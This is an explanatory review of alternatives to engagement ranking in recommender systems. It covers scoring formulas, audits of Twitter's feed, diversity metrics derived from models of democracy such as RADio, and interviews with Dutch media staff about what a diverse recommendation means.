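# Diversity, agonism and autonomy as alternatives to engagement in recommender systems

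## How engagement ranking works and where another value can enter

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items from a large pool for each user. They fill the feeds of social media, news apps, video sites and online shops, so they determine much of what billions of people see each day. Most large platforms order items mainly by predicted engagement, meaning the clicks, likes, replies, shares and viewing time each item is likely to get from the user.

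Scholars in law, political theory, philosophy and computer science have proposed ranking for ends other than engagement, such as diversity, agonism and autonomy. Proponents of diversity want each user's list to include a range of topics, sources or viewpoints, and some derive the right range from a theory of democracy. Agonism, which the political theorist Chantal Mouffe developed, is the view that political conflict cannot be eliminated and that opposing sides should contest it as legitimate adversaries. Autonomy means governing one's own choices. Some writers think this requires acting on desires one endorses, while others think it only requires having the means to steer the recommendations.

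In *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2024) list 32 values that these systems could serve, from privacy and mental health to environmental sustainability. They merged four earlier compilations, one of them a large BBC user study, and took the result to a workshop of about 40 people from the Partnership on AI, a non-profit network of companies, universities and civil society groups. Nearly all the participants were based in the US, a bias the organisers expected and tried to offset with African and feminist ethical traditions. The list includes diversity, and it groups autonomy with agency and efficacy in one entry. It does not include agonism; the nearest entry is "tolerance, constructive discourse".

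### From candidate pool to ordered list

The 2022 preprint of *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* describes a simplified design that many commercial systems share. Moderation first removes items that break the platform's rules. When a user opens the app, a fast and fairly crude filter narrows the remaining items, possibly billions, to a candidate pool of a few hundred or a few thousand. A slower model scores each candidate, and the top scorers go forward. Many systems then re-rank these items by comparing them with one another, for instance to stop one topic or source from filling the screen.

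Engagement enters at the scoring step. A model trained on past behaviour estimates, for user u and item i, the probability pₐ(u, i) that the user will take action a, such as clicking or replying. The platform's staff give each action a weight wₐ, and the score is the weighted sum:

score(u, i) = Σₐ wₐ · pₐ(u, i)

When the system orders items, it maximises a ranking objective, the weighted sum of the predicted chances of each user action. Suppose the model gives post A a 0.30 chance of a click and a 0.10 chance of a reply, and gives post B 0.20 and 0.02. A click has weight 1 and a reply has weight 10. Post A scores 0.30 + 10 × 0.10 = 1.3 and post B scores 0.20 + 10 × 0.02 = 0.4, so A ranks first. Replies account for 0.8 of the 0.9-point gap, largely because a reply has ten times the weight of a click.

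Real platforms can weight replies even more heavily. Twitter published its formula in 2023, the first major platform to do so, according to Arvind Narayanan's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. In that formula, a reply counted as much as 27 retweets or 54 likes, and a reply that the tweet's author answered counted as much as 75 retweets, according to *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics. X, as Twitter is now called, released new code in January 2026, as PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reported. The predictions now come from a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, but the final score is still a weighted combination of predicted engagement, according to *X algorithm*, xAI's documentation for the code.

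### What platforms get from engagement

Platforms care about engagement mostly as a route to retention, meaning that people keep coming back. Cunningham (2023) writes in *Ranking by Engagement* that a platform would choose retention over engagement if it had to. The evidence that engagement ranking helps comes from experiments in which platforms give some users a chronological feed instead. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) collected such results in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, around a one-day workshop of 18 people, with staff from seven major platforms. In a 2018 Facebook test, time spent by users given the chronological feed fell by 3% after ten days and was still falling when the test stopped. In 2020, it fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram, averaged over three months. Users whom Twitter had kept on a chronological feed since 2016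 saw about 38% fewer posts a day.

These effects are large, and anyone who proposes a different objective has to account for them. But the experiments do not isolate the effect of engagement, because the comparison feed in each was the full production system, which also includes terms for the quality of posts and hundreds of other adjustments. In the 2020 tests, the chronological feed raised the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram, probably because removing the ranking also removed the quality filters.

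Engineers also often defend engagement ranking on principle, telling advocates of quality measures, such as Cunningham, that users reveal their preferences by what they engage with and that overruling those preferences is paternalistic. Cunningham replies that engagement records only immediate appeal. If shops sold apples on looks alone, customers would get good-looking apples with no taste. Engagement is a reasonable measure for a joke or a photograph, because most of the value is in the first impression. It works less well for a headline, because readers cannot see at a glance whether it is true, and a publisher willing to lie has more clickable headlines to choose from. Cunningham and colleagues quote a related admission by Mark Zuckerberg in 2018 that people engage more with posts that come close to breaking the rules, even when they say afterwards that they dislike them.

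### An audit of Twitter's ranking

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of whether engagement ranking matches users' preferences, run with 806 US Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets in each person's engagement-ranked timeline, and the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw both sets mixed in random order. For each tweet, they rated the author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also judged the partisan leaning, any hostility towards the other side, and how the tweet made them feel about each side.

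The team reported each difference in standard deviations (SD), a measure of spread, where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 medium. Compared with the chronological set, tweets in the engagement set expressed more anger (0.47 SD), were more partisan (0.24 SD) and contained more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies (0.24 SD). They also left readers feeling worse about their opponents (−0.17 SD) and slightly better about their own side (0.08 SD). Among political tweets alone, the gap in expressed anger reached 0.75 SD. GPT-4, a language model, gave qualitatively similar answers to the same questions about the tweets.

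Participants liked the engagement set slightly better overall (0.06 SD), but they liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological set (−0.18 SD). So the objection to engagement ranking is strongest for political tweets, and the results don't show that users dislike the algorithm's choices in general.

Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed built on stated preferences. They scored each of a participant's roughly twenty tweets 1, 0 or −1 according to whether the participant wanted more like it, and kept the top ten. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, almost entirely because it dropped tweets by the reader's political opponents. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side barely changed. An advocate of diversity would see the removal of opponents' tweets as a loss, even though every reader got more of what they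 had asked for. The problem may be fixable, because when the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without such hostility, the feed became much less hostile and exposure to the reader's own side did not rise. It is hard to conclude more from a simulation with only twenty tweets to choose from, half of them already picked for engagement.

*Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023) also found that the ranking favoured emotionally charged and toxic tweets. A study of X, described in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, compared posts with the values users said they held. Posts from followed accounts reflected those values, but the values in content the algorithm was more likely to amplify correlated negatively with the users' own.

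It is much less clear whether any of this changes people for long. The 2023 audit covered a single point in time, its sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole, and participants reported their feelings straight after each tweet. Cunningham and colleagues report that experiments that alter a whole feed for one to six months typically move broad measures such as well-being or polarization by less than 0.05 SD. But those experiments miss any effects of publishers changing what they write, because they alter only a few users' feeds and publishers keep writing for everyone else's.

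### Three places to put another value

A designer who wants something besides engagement can add a term to the score, give the user a control, or constrain or re-rank the finished list.

The smallest change is to add a term to the score. In the example of posts A and B, suppose a model also predicts the probability that the user would call each post worthwhile in a survey, and gives 0.2 for A and 0.6 for B. If this prediction has weight w, A scores 1.3 + 0.2w and B scores 0.4 + 0.6w. B overtakes A when 0.4w exceeds 0.9, or when w is above 2.25. At a weight of 2, A still leads by 1.7 to 1.6, so a platform can truthfully announce that it ranks by survey answers without changing the order of these two posts.

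The numbers for such a term can come from behaviour, surveys or human raters. Platforms have far more data on behaviour than from surveys or raters, so they train models to predict how everyone else would have answered. Five of the seven platforms at the 2024 paper's workshop said they already used item surveys, although the Knight-Georgetown Institute calls surveys as ranking signals "far from pervasive". The predictions are weak; one platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, which means the predictions explain about 4% of the variation. People also answer "do you like this post?" and "is this post good for the world?" quite differently, so the wording of the question matters. Even so, when Facebook added a predicted "worth your time" answer to its ranking of political posts in 2020, views of misinformation fell by 12% over a 15-day test.

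Practitioners also told Cunningham and colleagues that many quality scores raise retention in the long run. Facebook removed several quality terms for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active, viewing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. When YouTube demoted videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time fell by 0.5% in three weeks but more than recovered within three months. Platforms usually decide whether to launch a change based on one or two weeks of data, so they will tend to reject values whose benefits take longer to appear.

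Controls such as a "see less like this" button, a list of blocked words or a switch to a chronological feed leave the decision with the user, but few people use them. On most platforms, uptake of controls other than following is a few percent at most, and estimates of how many Twitter users opted out of the algorithmic feed range from 1% to 10%. Defaults matter far more. An internal Meta document from 2021 recorded that 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to turn the setting on, while 35% left them hidden when hiding was the default. Still, the few people who use controls provide useful information. Facebook used signals such as clicks on the X in a post's corner to predict "dislikes", and survey ratings of posts as worth people's time rose by 3.3%.

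Some values fit neither a score nor a button, because they belong to the list as a whole. Diversity is the standard case: no single article is diverse. A constraint handles this bluntly, for example by allowing at most two items from one publisher whatever their scores. Re-ranking is more gradual and needs a measure. The usual one is intra-list distance, the average distance between all pairs of items in a list S of k items:

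ILD(S) = [2 / (k(k − 1))] · Σ d(i, j), summed over every pair i, j in S

Here d(i, j) is any number for how unlike two items are. As Ohsaka and Togashi (2023), in *A Critical Reexamination of Intra-List Distance and Dispersion*, set it out, the basic method then looks for the list that maximises

(1 − λ) · average relevance of S + λ · diversity of S

where relevance is typically the engagement score and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much relevance to give up. Say there are two slots. The top article has relevance 0.9, the runner-up has 0.8 but covers the same story (distance 0.1), and a third has 0.5 and covers something else (distance 0.9 from the top one). The two near-twins earn 0.85(1 − λ) + 0.1λ and the mixed pair earns 0.7(1 − λ) + 0.9λ, so the mixed pair wins once λ passes about 0.16. Checking every possible list is hopeless for a large pool. Engineers therefore build the list greedily,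 adding at each step the item that raises the total most.

Platforms already diversify their lists to some extent, since variety tends to please users up to a point. But maximising the average distance between items can fill a list with near-duplicates, as Ohsaka and Togashi proved and then confirmed on film and shopping data. If articles sit on a line from 0 (far left) to 1 (far right), a list with two at each end has an average distance of 0.67, while a list of four spread evenly has 0.56. The first list scores higher even though it has nothing in the middle. Dispersion, the smallest distance between any two items, is higher for the second list, though it can miss pairs that are far apart.

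Both measures capture descriptive diversity, which is how much the items differ from one another, but neither specifies which differences should count. A feed that mixes football, recipes and celebrity gossip can score as high as one that mixes opposing views on a tax bill, unless someone has decided beforehand that the distance should measure views on the bill.

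## Diversity metrics derived from models of democracy

The purpose of news determines which differences between articles should count as diversity in a news feed. *On the Democratic Role of News Recommenders* (Helberger, 2019) uses theories of democracy to define that purpose. Helberger argues that the news media have two roles in a democracy, informing citizens and providing a forum where different opinions meet. Personalisation helps inform people because it can match articles to a reader's interests and knowledge. But it can leave them without a shared forum if everyone ends up reading something different. Theories of democracy give these two roles different weight, so they imply different standards for a good recommender.

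Helberger, an information law scholar at the University of Amsterdam, develops liberal, participatory and deliberative models of democracy, and sketches a critical one more briefly. *Recommenders with a mission* (Vrijenhoek, Möller and colleagues, 2020), which Helberger co-wrote, translates the four models into five metrics. The metrics are meant to capture normative diversity, which is diversity judged against a stated social purpose.

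### Four models and what they require

In the liberal model, a citizen's main political act is voting. Between elections people may read whatever they freely choose, which Helberger accepts may be cat videos and celebrity news. The press has to cover elections properly and warn the public in a crisis. A liberal recommender therefore follows each reader's interests, may give popular views the most space, and lets readers change its settings or give up some personalisation for privacy. It does not nudge them towards more serious content. Helberger also sees a use for filter bubbles, the narrow selections of agreeable content that critics of personalisation fear. A liberal democracy relies on experts, and someone who reads little except energy policy may become one. The dangers in this model are manipulation and platforms whose data give them too much power over opinion.

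Citizens have greater responsibilities in the participatory model. They govern their community together, so they must follow politics and put the common good before their own interests. Editors use a participatory recommender to draw attention to what people should know. It can nudge someone who mostly reads sport towards political news, and it shows the main political viewpoints in proportion to their standing in society. Because the aim is to get people involved, articles may be emotional or rousing, and they should come in forms that suit different readers. Helberger adds that editors who choose on the public's behalf should explain to the public how they choose.

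Deliberative democrats think that politics should work through reasoned public discussion aimed at agreement, and that people form their opinions partly by hearing other people's. A deliberative recommender gives opinions equal space regardless of how many people hold them, and favours an impartial, rational tone. It can also use data about a reader's beliefs to show her arguments she has not met, which a liberal might find intrusive. Helberger thinks public service media are more likely to build such a system than social media platforms are.

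The critical model is based on the objection that the calm, reasonable style of deliberation hides inequalities and favours people who already talk that way. A critical recommender gives prominence to marginalised groups, pushes readers to encounter them, and leaves room for emotion and provocation. Helberger doubts that the market would produce one and suggests that NGOs, civil rights groups or public service media might.

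These requirements conflict. A feed that follows the reader's interests does well under the liberal model and very badly under the participatory one, and a deliberative democrat who prefers balance would worry about a rousing participatory feed. Helberger concludes that there is "no gold standard" for a democratic recommender. She counts social media feeds and early news personalisation as liberal. This classification is generous to feeds ranked by engagement, because the liberal defence holds only if the feed reflects what readers would freely choose. The Twitter audit by Milli and colleagues suggests that, for political tweets, it often does not.

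### The five metrics and their targets

Each metric compares the recommended list with the reader's history, other readers' lists or the pool of available articles. The table gives the targets that Vrijenhoek and colleagues set for each model, with a dash where they set none.

| Metric | Liberal | Participatory | Deliberative | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration, topic | close to the reader's history | far from it | – | – |
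| Calibration, style and complexity | close to the reader's history | close to it | – | – |
| Fragmentation | high | low | low | – |
| Activation | – | medium | low | high |
| Representation | – | reflective | equal | inverse |
| Alternative voices | – | medium | – | high |

Calibration measures how closely a list matches what the reader has read before. Let r(c|u) be the share of category c in the history of reader u, and q(c|u) its share in the list:

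Calibration = Σ_c r(c|u) · log [ r(c|u) / q̃(c|u) ]

This is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is zero when the two are identical. The tilde marks a small correction that gives every category a nonzero share of the list, because the formula would otherwise divide by zero when a category was missing. If a reader's history is half politics and half sport and the list is 80% politics and 20% sport, the score is about 0.22 with natural logarithms. The categories can be topics or levels of difficulty. A participatory recommender should match the difficulty of articles to the reader but depart from her usual topics. Because the history records her clicks, a well-calibrated list can reproduce any gap between what she clicks on and what she wants.

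Fragmentation compares readers with one another. A clustering program first groups articles about the same event into story chains, and the metric then measures the overlap between two readers' ranked lists, Q₁ and Q₂:

Fragmentation = 1 − (1 − s) · Σ_d s^(d−1) · A_d, summed over every depth d = 1, 2, 3, …

Here A_d is the proportion of stories that the two lists share in their top d places, and s, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly attention fades down the list. With s = 0.5, two readers who have only one story in common get a fragmentation score of 0.31 if it tops both lists and 0.81 if it comes second in both. The overall score is the average over all pairs of readers. A low score means that people are hearing about the same events, which participatory and deliberative democrats want, while a liberal can tolerate a high score. For the critical model, the team write in the text that the score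 should be low but leave the entry in their table blank.

Activation uses the emotional strength of an article as a stand-in for its power to move people to act. A sentiment program rates each text from −1 (very negative) to 1 (very positive), and the metric drops the sign and averages over the list q and the pool p:

Activation = ( |polarity(q)| − |polarity(p)| ) / 2

A positive score means the list is more emotional than the pool. Vrijenhoek and colleagues give the range as −1 to 1, but the formula halves the difference between two averages that each lie between 0 and 1, so the range is −0.5 to 0.5. A deliberative recommender should score low, a critical one high, and a participatory one somewhere in between.

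Representation concerns opinions. It has the same form as calibration, with p(o) as the target share of opinion o and q(o|u) as its share in the list that reader u gets:

Representation = Σ_o p(o) · log [ p(o) / q̃(o|u) ]

The value of p depends on the model. The participatory model uses each opinion's actual share of the pool (the reflective target). The deliberative model gives every opinion the same share (equal). The critical model inverts the pool's distribution, so that the rarest opinion gets the largest share (inverse). A lower score is better in every case.

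Alternative voices deals with who is speaking. Vrijenhoek and colleagues adapted it from a fairness measure for loans to poorer and richer regions:

Alternative voices = (q⁺ / p⁺) / (q⁻ / p⁻)

The plus sign marks mentions of people from a protected group, such as an ethnic minority, and the minus sign marks mentions of everyone else. Suppose the pool mentions 100 people from the protected group and 400 others, while the list mentions 4 and 8. The score is (4/100) / (8/400) = 2, so the list favours the protected group by a factor of two. The team wrongly writes that a value above 1 means more people from unprotected groups. A developer who followed this explanation would reward lists for leaving minorities out. The version published in 2021 still contains this error, the wrong range for activation and the mismatch on fragmentation. It also adds a medium target for alternative voices under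 the deliberative model.

### The same list under three theories

Suppose the pool contains three opinions on a tax bill, with shares of 60%, 30% and 10%, and a reader's list has the same mix. The list gets a perfect score of 0 against the reflective target.

Against the equal target, each p(o) is one third:

⅓ · [ ln(0.333/0.6) + ln(0.333/0.3) + ln(0.333/0.1) ] ≈ 0.24

Vrijenhoek and colleagues give no formula for the inverse target. One natural choice is to take the reciprocal of each share and rescale the results to add up to 1. The reciprocals are 1.67, 3.33 and 10, which gives targets of 11%, 22% and 67%, and the list now scores about 1.01. So the same list is ideal for a participatory democrat, mediocre for a deliberative democrat and poor for a critical theorist, although all three used the same formula.

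The score also depends on how the analyst divides opinions into categories. KL divergence treats each category as unrelated to the others, so two versions of one position count as just as different as two opposed positions. Suppose the analyst splits the 60% opinion into two opinions with 30% each. The equal target becomes a quarter for each of four opinions, and the deliberative score drops from 0.24 to 0.09, although no article has changed. A publisher could unintentionally improve its score this way.

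The inverse target, at least in its reciprocal form, can also give most of the list to the rarest opinion. With shares of 60%, 39% and 1%, that opinion would get about 96%. A rare opinion may come from a marginalised group, or it may be a conspiracy theory that few journalists take seriously, and the formula treats both the same way. In a later paper, Vrijenhoek and different co-authors specify that a critical recommender should not promote hate speech or conspiracy theories. An editor would have to enforce that separately.

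### One distance for all five metrics

The five formulas produce numbers on different scales. Calibration runs from zero to infinity, activation can be negative, and alternative voices equals 1 when balanced. That makes them hard to compare and harder to explain to a news editor. All except fragmentation also ignore order, so an article in tenth place counts as much as one at the top. To fix both problems, *RADio* (Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues, 2022) rebuilt all five as versions of one measure. *RADio\** (Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues, 2024) is an extended version with more tests.

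RADio replaces KL with the Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence. It compares the target P and the list Q with their average M, instead of directly with each other:

JS(P, Q) = ½ · KL(P, M) + ½ · KL(Q, M), where M = (P + Q) / 2

KL changes when P and Q swap places, and it can grow without limit when the list lacks something the target contains. JS is the same in both directions and, with base-2 logarithms, lies between 0 and 1. The team use its square root, which is a true distance in the mathematical sense, so going from one distribution to another through a third is never shorter than going directly. In the tax example, the list's distances from the reflective, equal and inverse targets are 0, 0.28 and 0.55.

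To account for order, each article gets a weight of 1 divided by its rank, and an opinion's share of the list becomes its share of the total weight. In a list of ten, a single article with a minority opinion counts for 10% without the weights. With them, it counts for 34% if it comes first and about 3% if it comes last. The team chose this steep discount because people browsing news look at only a small fraction of what is on offer.

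Defining a metric in this framework requires choosing a feature, a distribution to compare it with, and whether the distance should be large or small. This makes the framework much more flexible than intra-list distance, which has no outside distribution for comparison.

Using a distance discards the direction of a difference, a drawback the team do not discuss. The original activation score had a sign, and the original alternative voices score distinguished between too few minority mentions and too many. Suppose a fifth of the people mentioned in the pool belong to a minority. A list that mentions nobody from the minority is about 0.33 away from the pool, and so is a list in which 57% of the mentions are of minority members. The original formula would have given the first list 0 and the second about 5.3. RADio's table of targets lists high divergence as the goal for alternative voices under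 the critical model, so a list with no minority voices can meet the target unless someone also checks the direction.

### Six algorithms on the Microsoft News Dataset

Vrijenhoek and colleagues tested the framework on the Microsoft News Dataset (MIND), which records the behavior of a million anonymous MSN News users between 12 October and 22 November 2019. They compared four neural news recommenders trained to predict clicks (LSTUR, NAML, NPA and NRMS) with a recommender that picks the most-clicked articles and one that picks at random. The table shows average distances for the top ten articles, with the rank weights. NDCG is a standard accuracy score that is higher when clicked articles appear nearer the top.

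| Algorithm | Calibration (topic) | Calibration (complexity) | Fragmentation | Activation | Representation | Alternative voices | NDCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTUR | 0.585 | 0.363 | 0.905 | 0.182 | 0.126 | 0.041 | 0.413 |
| NAML | 0.571 | 0.359 | 0.884 | 0.184 | 0.123 | 0.038 | 0.409 |
| NPA | 0.584 | 0.362 | 0.898 | 0.184 | 0.136 | 0.039 | 0.407 |
| NRMS | 0.566 | 0.355 | 0.887 | 0.179 | 0.128 | 0.036 | 0.416 |
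| Most popular | 0.653 | 0.348 | 0.892 | 0.195 | 0.127 | 0.034 | 0.275 |
| Random | 0.664 | 0.398 | 0.944 | 0.272 | 0.258 | 0.070 | 0.295 |

The clearest result is on topic calibration, where the neural networks stay closer to readers' histories (0.57 to 0.58) than the most-popular and random lists (0.65 and 0.66). This is unsurprising for systems trained on clicks, but it suggests the metric detects a real difference. Otherwise the neural networks barely differ from one another, and on representation and alternative voices they barely differ from the most-popular list either. Intra-list distance separates the neural networks even less, with scores between 0.984 and 0.990.

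The results are harder to interpret in terms of democracy. In the 2022 paper, Vrijenhoek and colleagues suggested that the neural networks would suit a public broadcaster with participatory values, because they had low fragmentation and low activation. But the paper's target for activation in the participatory model is medium, and the networks' fragmentation of about 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1 is low only compared with the random recommender's 0.94. The most-popular list was less fragmented than two of the four networks. The 2024 version replaces this example with a liberal one, an organisation that wants to help readers find topics they like, which fits the calibration results much better.

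Both versions also imagine a publisher that wants a small "A different perspective" section based on critical principles. The random recommender scores best for this, with the highest distances on representation and alternative voices. The team call the conclusion that random picks suit critical values "moot" and advise developers to optimise for the metrics directly. The loss of direction matters here because random picks have no tendency to favour minorities and, as the team note, should reflect the overall supply. But the metric scores each list separately, and a short list can differ greatly from the pool by chance even when thousands of such lists together match it. It remains unclear why the random lists differ from the pool about twice as much as the others.

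Scoring each list separately is also stricter than the principle Vrijenhoek and colleagues first stated in 2020, that a single recommendation need not cover the whole spectrum of opinion as long as all the recommendations together do. Suppose there are two opinions, and two readers each see a different one. Together their lists are balanced, but each list is 0.56 away from the equal target, so the average is also 0.56. A deliberative democrat would probably prefer the stricter measure here, since neither reader has met the other opinion.

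The choice of divergence has a limited effect on the results. Vrijenhoek and colleagues report that KL and JS divergence rank the algorithms in the same order, but their figures show an exception. On representation, the most-popular list scores lowest under KL but only third lowest under JS. The gaps between these algorithms are tiny, however, and both measures put the random recommender far from the rest.

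Other design choices matter more. The average topic calibration distance was around 0.6 when the team used broad categories such as "sports", and around 0.8 for the same recommendations when it used subcategories such as American football and baseball. When the team pooled each reader's earlier recommendations with the current one, the distance fell over time, by 0.06 on average for the neural networks and by 0.03 for random picks. Part of the fall comes from having more articles, which makes small categories less likely to be missing. An editor can therefore learn very little from a score of 0.6 without a comparison and a full account of how it was calculated.

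### Crude proxies and a pool that is already biased

MIND has no labels for opinions, emotional tone or minority status, so the team used substitutes. For opinions, they counted mentions of politicians and parties. For activation, they used the strength of a sentiment score, as in the original proposal. They counted a person as a minority voice if the software could not match the name to a Wikipedia page. This rule makes a private citizen quoted in a local story a minority voice and Barack Obama a majority one. The team call it "largely oversimplified". Even with this rule, most articles contained no alternative voices. The team had no correct labels for comparison, so they could not measure how often their own were wrong.

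*RADio-* (Vrijenhoek, 2024), a workshop paper that presents a simpler version of the code, describes how the method for measuring opinions can fail. The software has to fetch the article, find the names in it, match each name to a database entry, and look up whether that person is a politician and for which party. An unusual spelling can cause an error, and so can an election that changes politicians' affiliations. Even if every step works, the result shows which politicians an article mentions, which doesn't establish what opinions it contains, because an article can name a politician in order to attack her.

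Large language models could now do much of this labelling, as GPT-4 did with tweets in the Twitter audit. But Vrijenhoek advises publishers against using off-the-shelf language models, because publishers neither control nor fully understand them. She prefers simple measures, "perhaps even 'stupid'" ones, whose faults people can see and argue about. This advice is sensible for a metric meant to prompt debate, but it means accepting errors that a better classifier would avoid. A publisher could instead have a language model label the articles and editors check a sample.

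Identifying minorities is difficult for reasons that better software won't fix. There is no internationally agreed definition of a minority. Programs that guess ethnicity or gender from names make mistakes, and those that allow only two genders misclassify transgender people. Race and ethnicity are also social categories, so a program is wrong to treat them as fixed facts about a person. Vrijenhoek and colleagues therefore insist that any system that promotes some voices over others must disclose its criteria and allow outsiders to audit them. They also concede that mentioning a minority doesn't necessarily give it a voice. The formula counts articles that refer to refugees only as a problem as well as those that quote a refugee at length.

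Activation has a similar weakness. The metric uses strong language as a sign that readers will act, but anger leads some people to act and others to withdraw. Equally intense joy and fury also get the same score, although a critical theorist would distinguish between them.

All the metrics that compare a list with the pool take the pool as given. If a newspaper publishes almost nothing by or about migrants, a recommender that reproduces this proportion gets a perfect reflective score. MIND shows how much selection can happen before a recommender runs. In the training data, sport made up 31.5% of all articles but only 11.6% of those that MSN showed users, while lifestyle rose from 4.5% to 10.4%. The algorithms in the test only reordered the articles that MSN had already picked, rarely more than 20 at a time, and this preselected set also served as the pool. Vrijenhoek and colleagues suggest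 comparing recommendations with an external benchmark instead, such as competitors' coverage or the parties' shares in government. Each benchmark has its own bias. A target based on parties in government, for example, excludes movements that have not yet won office.

The metrics also measure little of what happens after people read. In the 2020 preprint, Vrijenhoek and colleagues acknowledge that none of them captures contestation, the disagreement and debate that a recommendation prompts, even though all four models ultimately aim at civic discussion or action. They suggest counting replies or shares. But engagement ranking already maximises these signals, and a reply count does not distinguish an argument between adversaries from an exchange of insults. The published version omits the paragraph on contestation. For an agonist, the lack of such a measure is a serious gap, because a list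 can contain every opinion in exactly the right proportion without any reader having to answer an opponent.

### Metrics as a start to editorial debate

Vrijenhoek and colleagues call the risk common to these problems the formalism trap, a term from research on fairness in machine learning for the mistake of thinking that a formula can capture the full meaning of a social concept. People have long argued about representation and equality, and expressing these ideas as a divergence does not settle the argument. The team say it would be "presumptuous" to claim that their metrics come close to covering such ideas. They defend the metrics on the grounds that recommender developers had neglected or oversimplified these ideas, and that an imperfect measure gives people something to correct.

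They therefore describe the metrics as "a starting point for discussion". A media company should first decide with its editors which model of democracy fits its mission. It can then look up the relevant metrics and targets, and decide how much accuracy to give up for them. It can also depart from the list. For example, a company that chooses the deliberative model might measure the balance between background articles and opinion pieces, because that is easier to count than opinions or closer to what its editors care about. The 2024 paper also includes managers and business staff in the discussion, since they will have to accept any loss of clicks. It warns of "ethics-washing", where a company reports meaningless metrics, and of outsiders who learn to game the scores to promote their own content.

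Bernstein, de Vreese and colleagues (2020) give a good reason to have this discussion before optimising anything. In a manifesto from a workshop on news recommenders at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, they warn that maximising an arbitrary measure of diversity without further thought can fragment and polarise the news supply. RADio only evaluates lists that another system has made. Using it to build lists is harder, because it scores whole lists, while most diversification methods use distances between pairs of articles.

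The weak point in this defence is that a company chooses the standard by which it judges itself. Vrijenhoek and colleagues observe that most current recommenders already fit the liberal model, though unintentionally. In their test, the networks trained purely on clicks did best on topic calibration. A publisher could therefore leave its click-driven system unchanged, say it follows the liberal model and report a good score. Helberger's liberal model also requires privacy, protection from manipulation and real control for readers over what they see, but none of the five metrics measures these.

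## What media organisations mean by a diverse recommendation

A media company has to decide what it means by diversity before it can choose a metric. Between December 2022 and March 2023, Vrijenhoek, Daniil and colleagues (2024), in *Diversity of What?*, interviewed twelve people at three Dutch public organisations facing this decision: six at a broadcaster, four at a library and two at a news organisation. All three were building a recommender or considering one. The participants included developers, product owners, business staff and people who select content.

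In a small experiment during each interview, the researchers showed the participant 15 items of the kind the organisation offers, with titles, summaries and cover photos, and asked for a diverse selection of five. Participants thought aloud as they chose, and the researchers were more interested in their reasons than in the final five. The researchers kept the instructions vague and did not describe the user who would receive the list, because they wanted to see what participants would ask about.

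### Three organisations and their goals

The news organisation wants to reach the widest possible audience and keep it well informed. It handles diversity mainly in the newsroom, through the choice of events, reporters and perspectives. Its staff therefore expect the pool of articles to be diverse before a recommender selects from it. The organisation was developing a personalised recommender to show readers important news they had missed. Editors can switch off its recommenders at any time.

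The broadcaster wants viewers to recognise themselves in its programmes and to encounter people unlike them and ideas they don't share. One participant said that colleagues tend to mix up two meanings of diversity: giving different people different recommendations, and covering a topic from several perspectives. A broadcaster could achieve one without the other, for instance by recommending a different topic to each viewer but covering each topic from only one perspective.

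The library wants to increase the number of people who read and how much they read. It also wants to correct biases in its collection, which contains a great many books by white American men. Some staff were content for a reader to stick to comics and manga, while others wanted to push readers towards more literary books.

All twelve participants mentioned topic as an aspect of diversity, and ten mentioned viewpoint. Ten also mentioned popularity, but they disagreed about whether it was a reason to recommend an item. Some at the library and the broadcaster thought popular items were probably what people were looking for. Another broadcaster participant saw no need to recommend them, since they would be on the website anyway. At the news organisation, one participant acknowledged that a sensational article would get more clicks than a serious one, but said that journalistic selection takes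 precedence. Only one participant mentioned sentiment, which RADio's activation metric depends on.

Participants often used culture, ethnicity, nationality and religion interchangeably. Several treated any item with an LGBTQ theme as diverse, regardless of the user. This makes sense if the user is straight, but the item may closely match what a gay user already reads.

The table shows how many people at each organisation mentioned each tactic for making a recommendation diverse.

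| Tactic | Broadcaster (of 6) | Library (of 4) | News organisation (of 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the items in the list differ from one another | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Pick items that each contain several perspectives or kinds of people | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Match the user's interests or needs | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Go beyond the user's interests | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Reflect society, or counter its imbalances | 4 | 2 | 0 |

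Ten of the twelve saw matching recommendations to the user as a form of diversity. They were thinking of people whom a standard offering serves badly, such as those who have difficulty reading. Recommender engineers would normally call this relevance and see it as something they give up to get diversity.

Intra-list distance does not measure diversity within an item. Five political talk shows, each with guests from all the main parties, would score close to zero if distance were based on topic or format, although the viewer would hear from every party five times. RADio's representation metric could score such a list as diverse, but only if someone had labelled the guests' opinions.

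Participants also sometimes wanted less variety. A library participant wanted books that fit the time a reader has, and the news organisation wanted only articles above a certain quality. An editor might keep the topic the same and vary the viewpoints. A metric that rewards difference in every aspect would penalise these choices.

### The case for a standard definition

Vrijenhoek and colleagues conclude that a standard definition of diversity is unlikely, and that each organisation should work out its own and explain it clearly. The variety of answers is weak evidence for this conclusion. People are likely to answer differently when the instructions are vague and the user is unspecified, and some participants talked more than others. The choice of items probably influenced the answers too, and the broadcaster's set changed between interviews because it included whatever was popular that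 day. Eleven of the participants were white and nine were men. The researchers acknowledge these limits, and they don't use the number of mentions to rank the aspects or tactics by importance.

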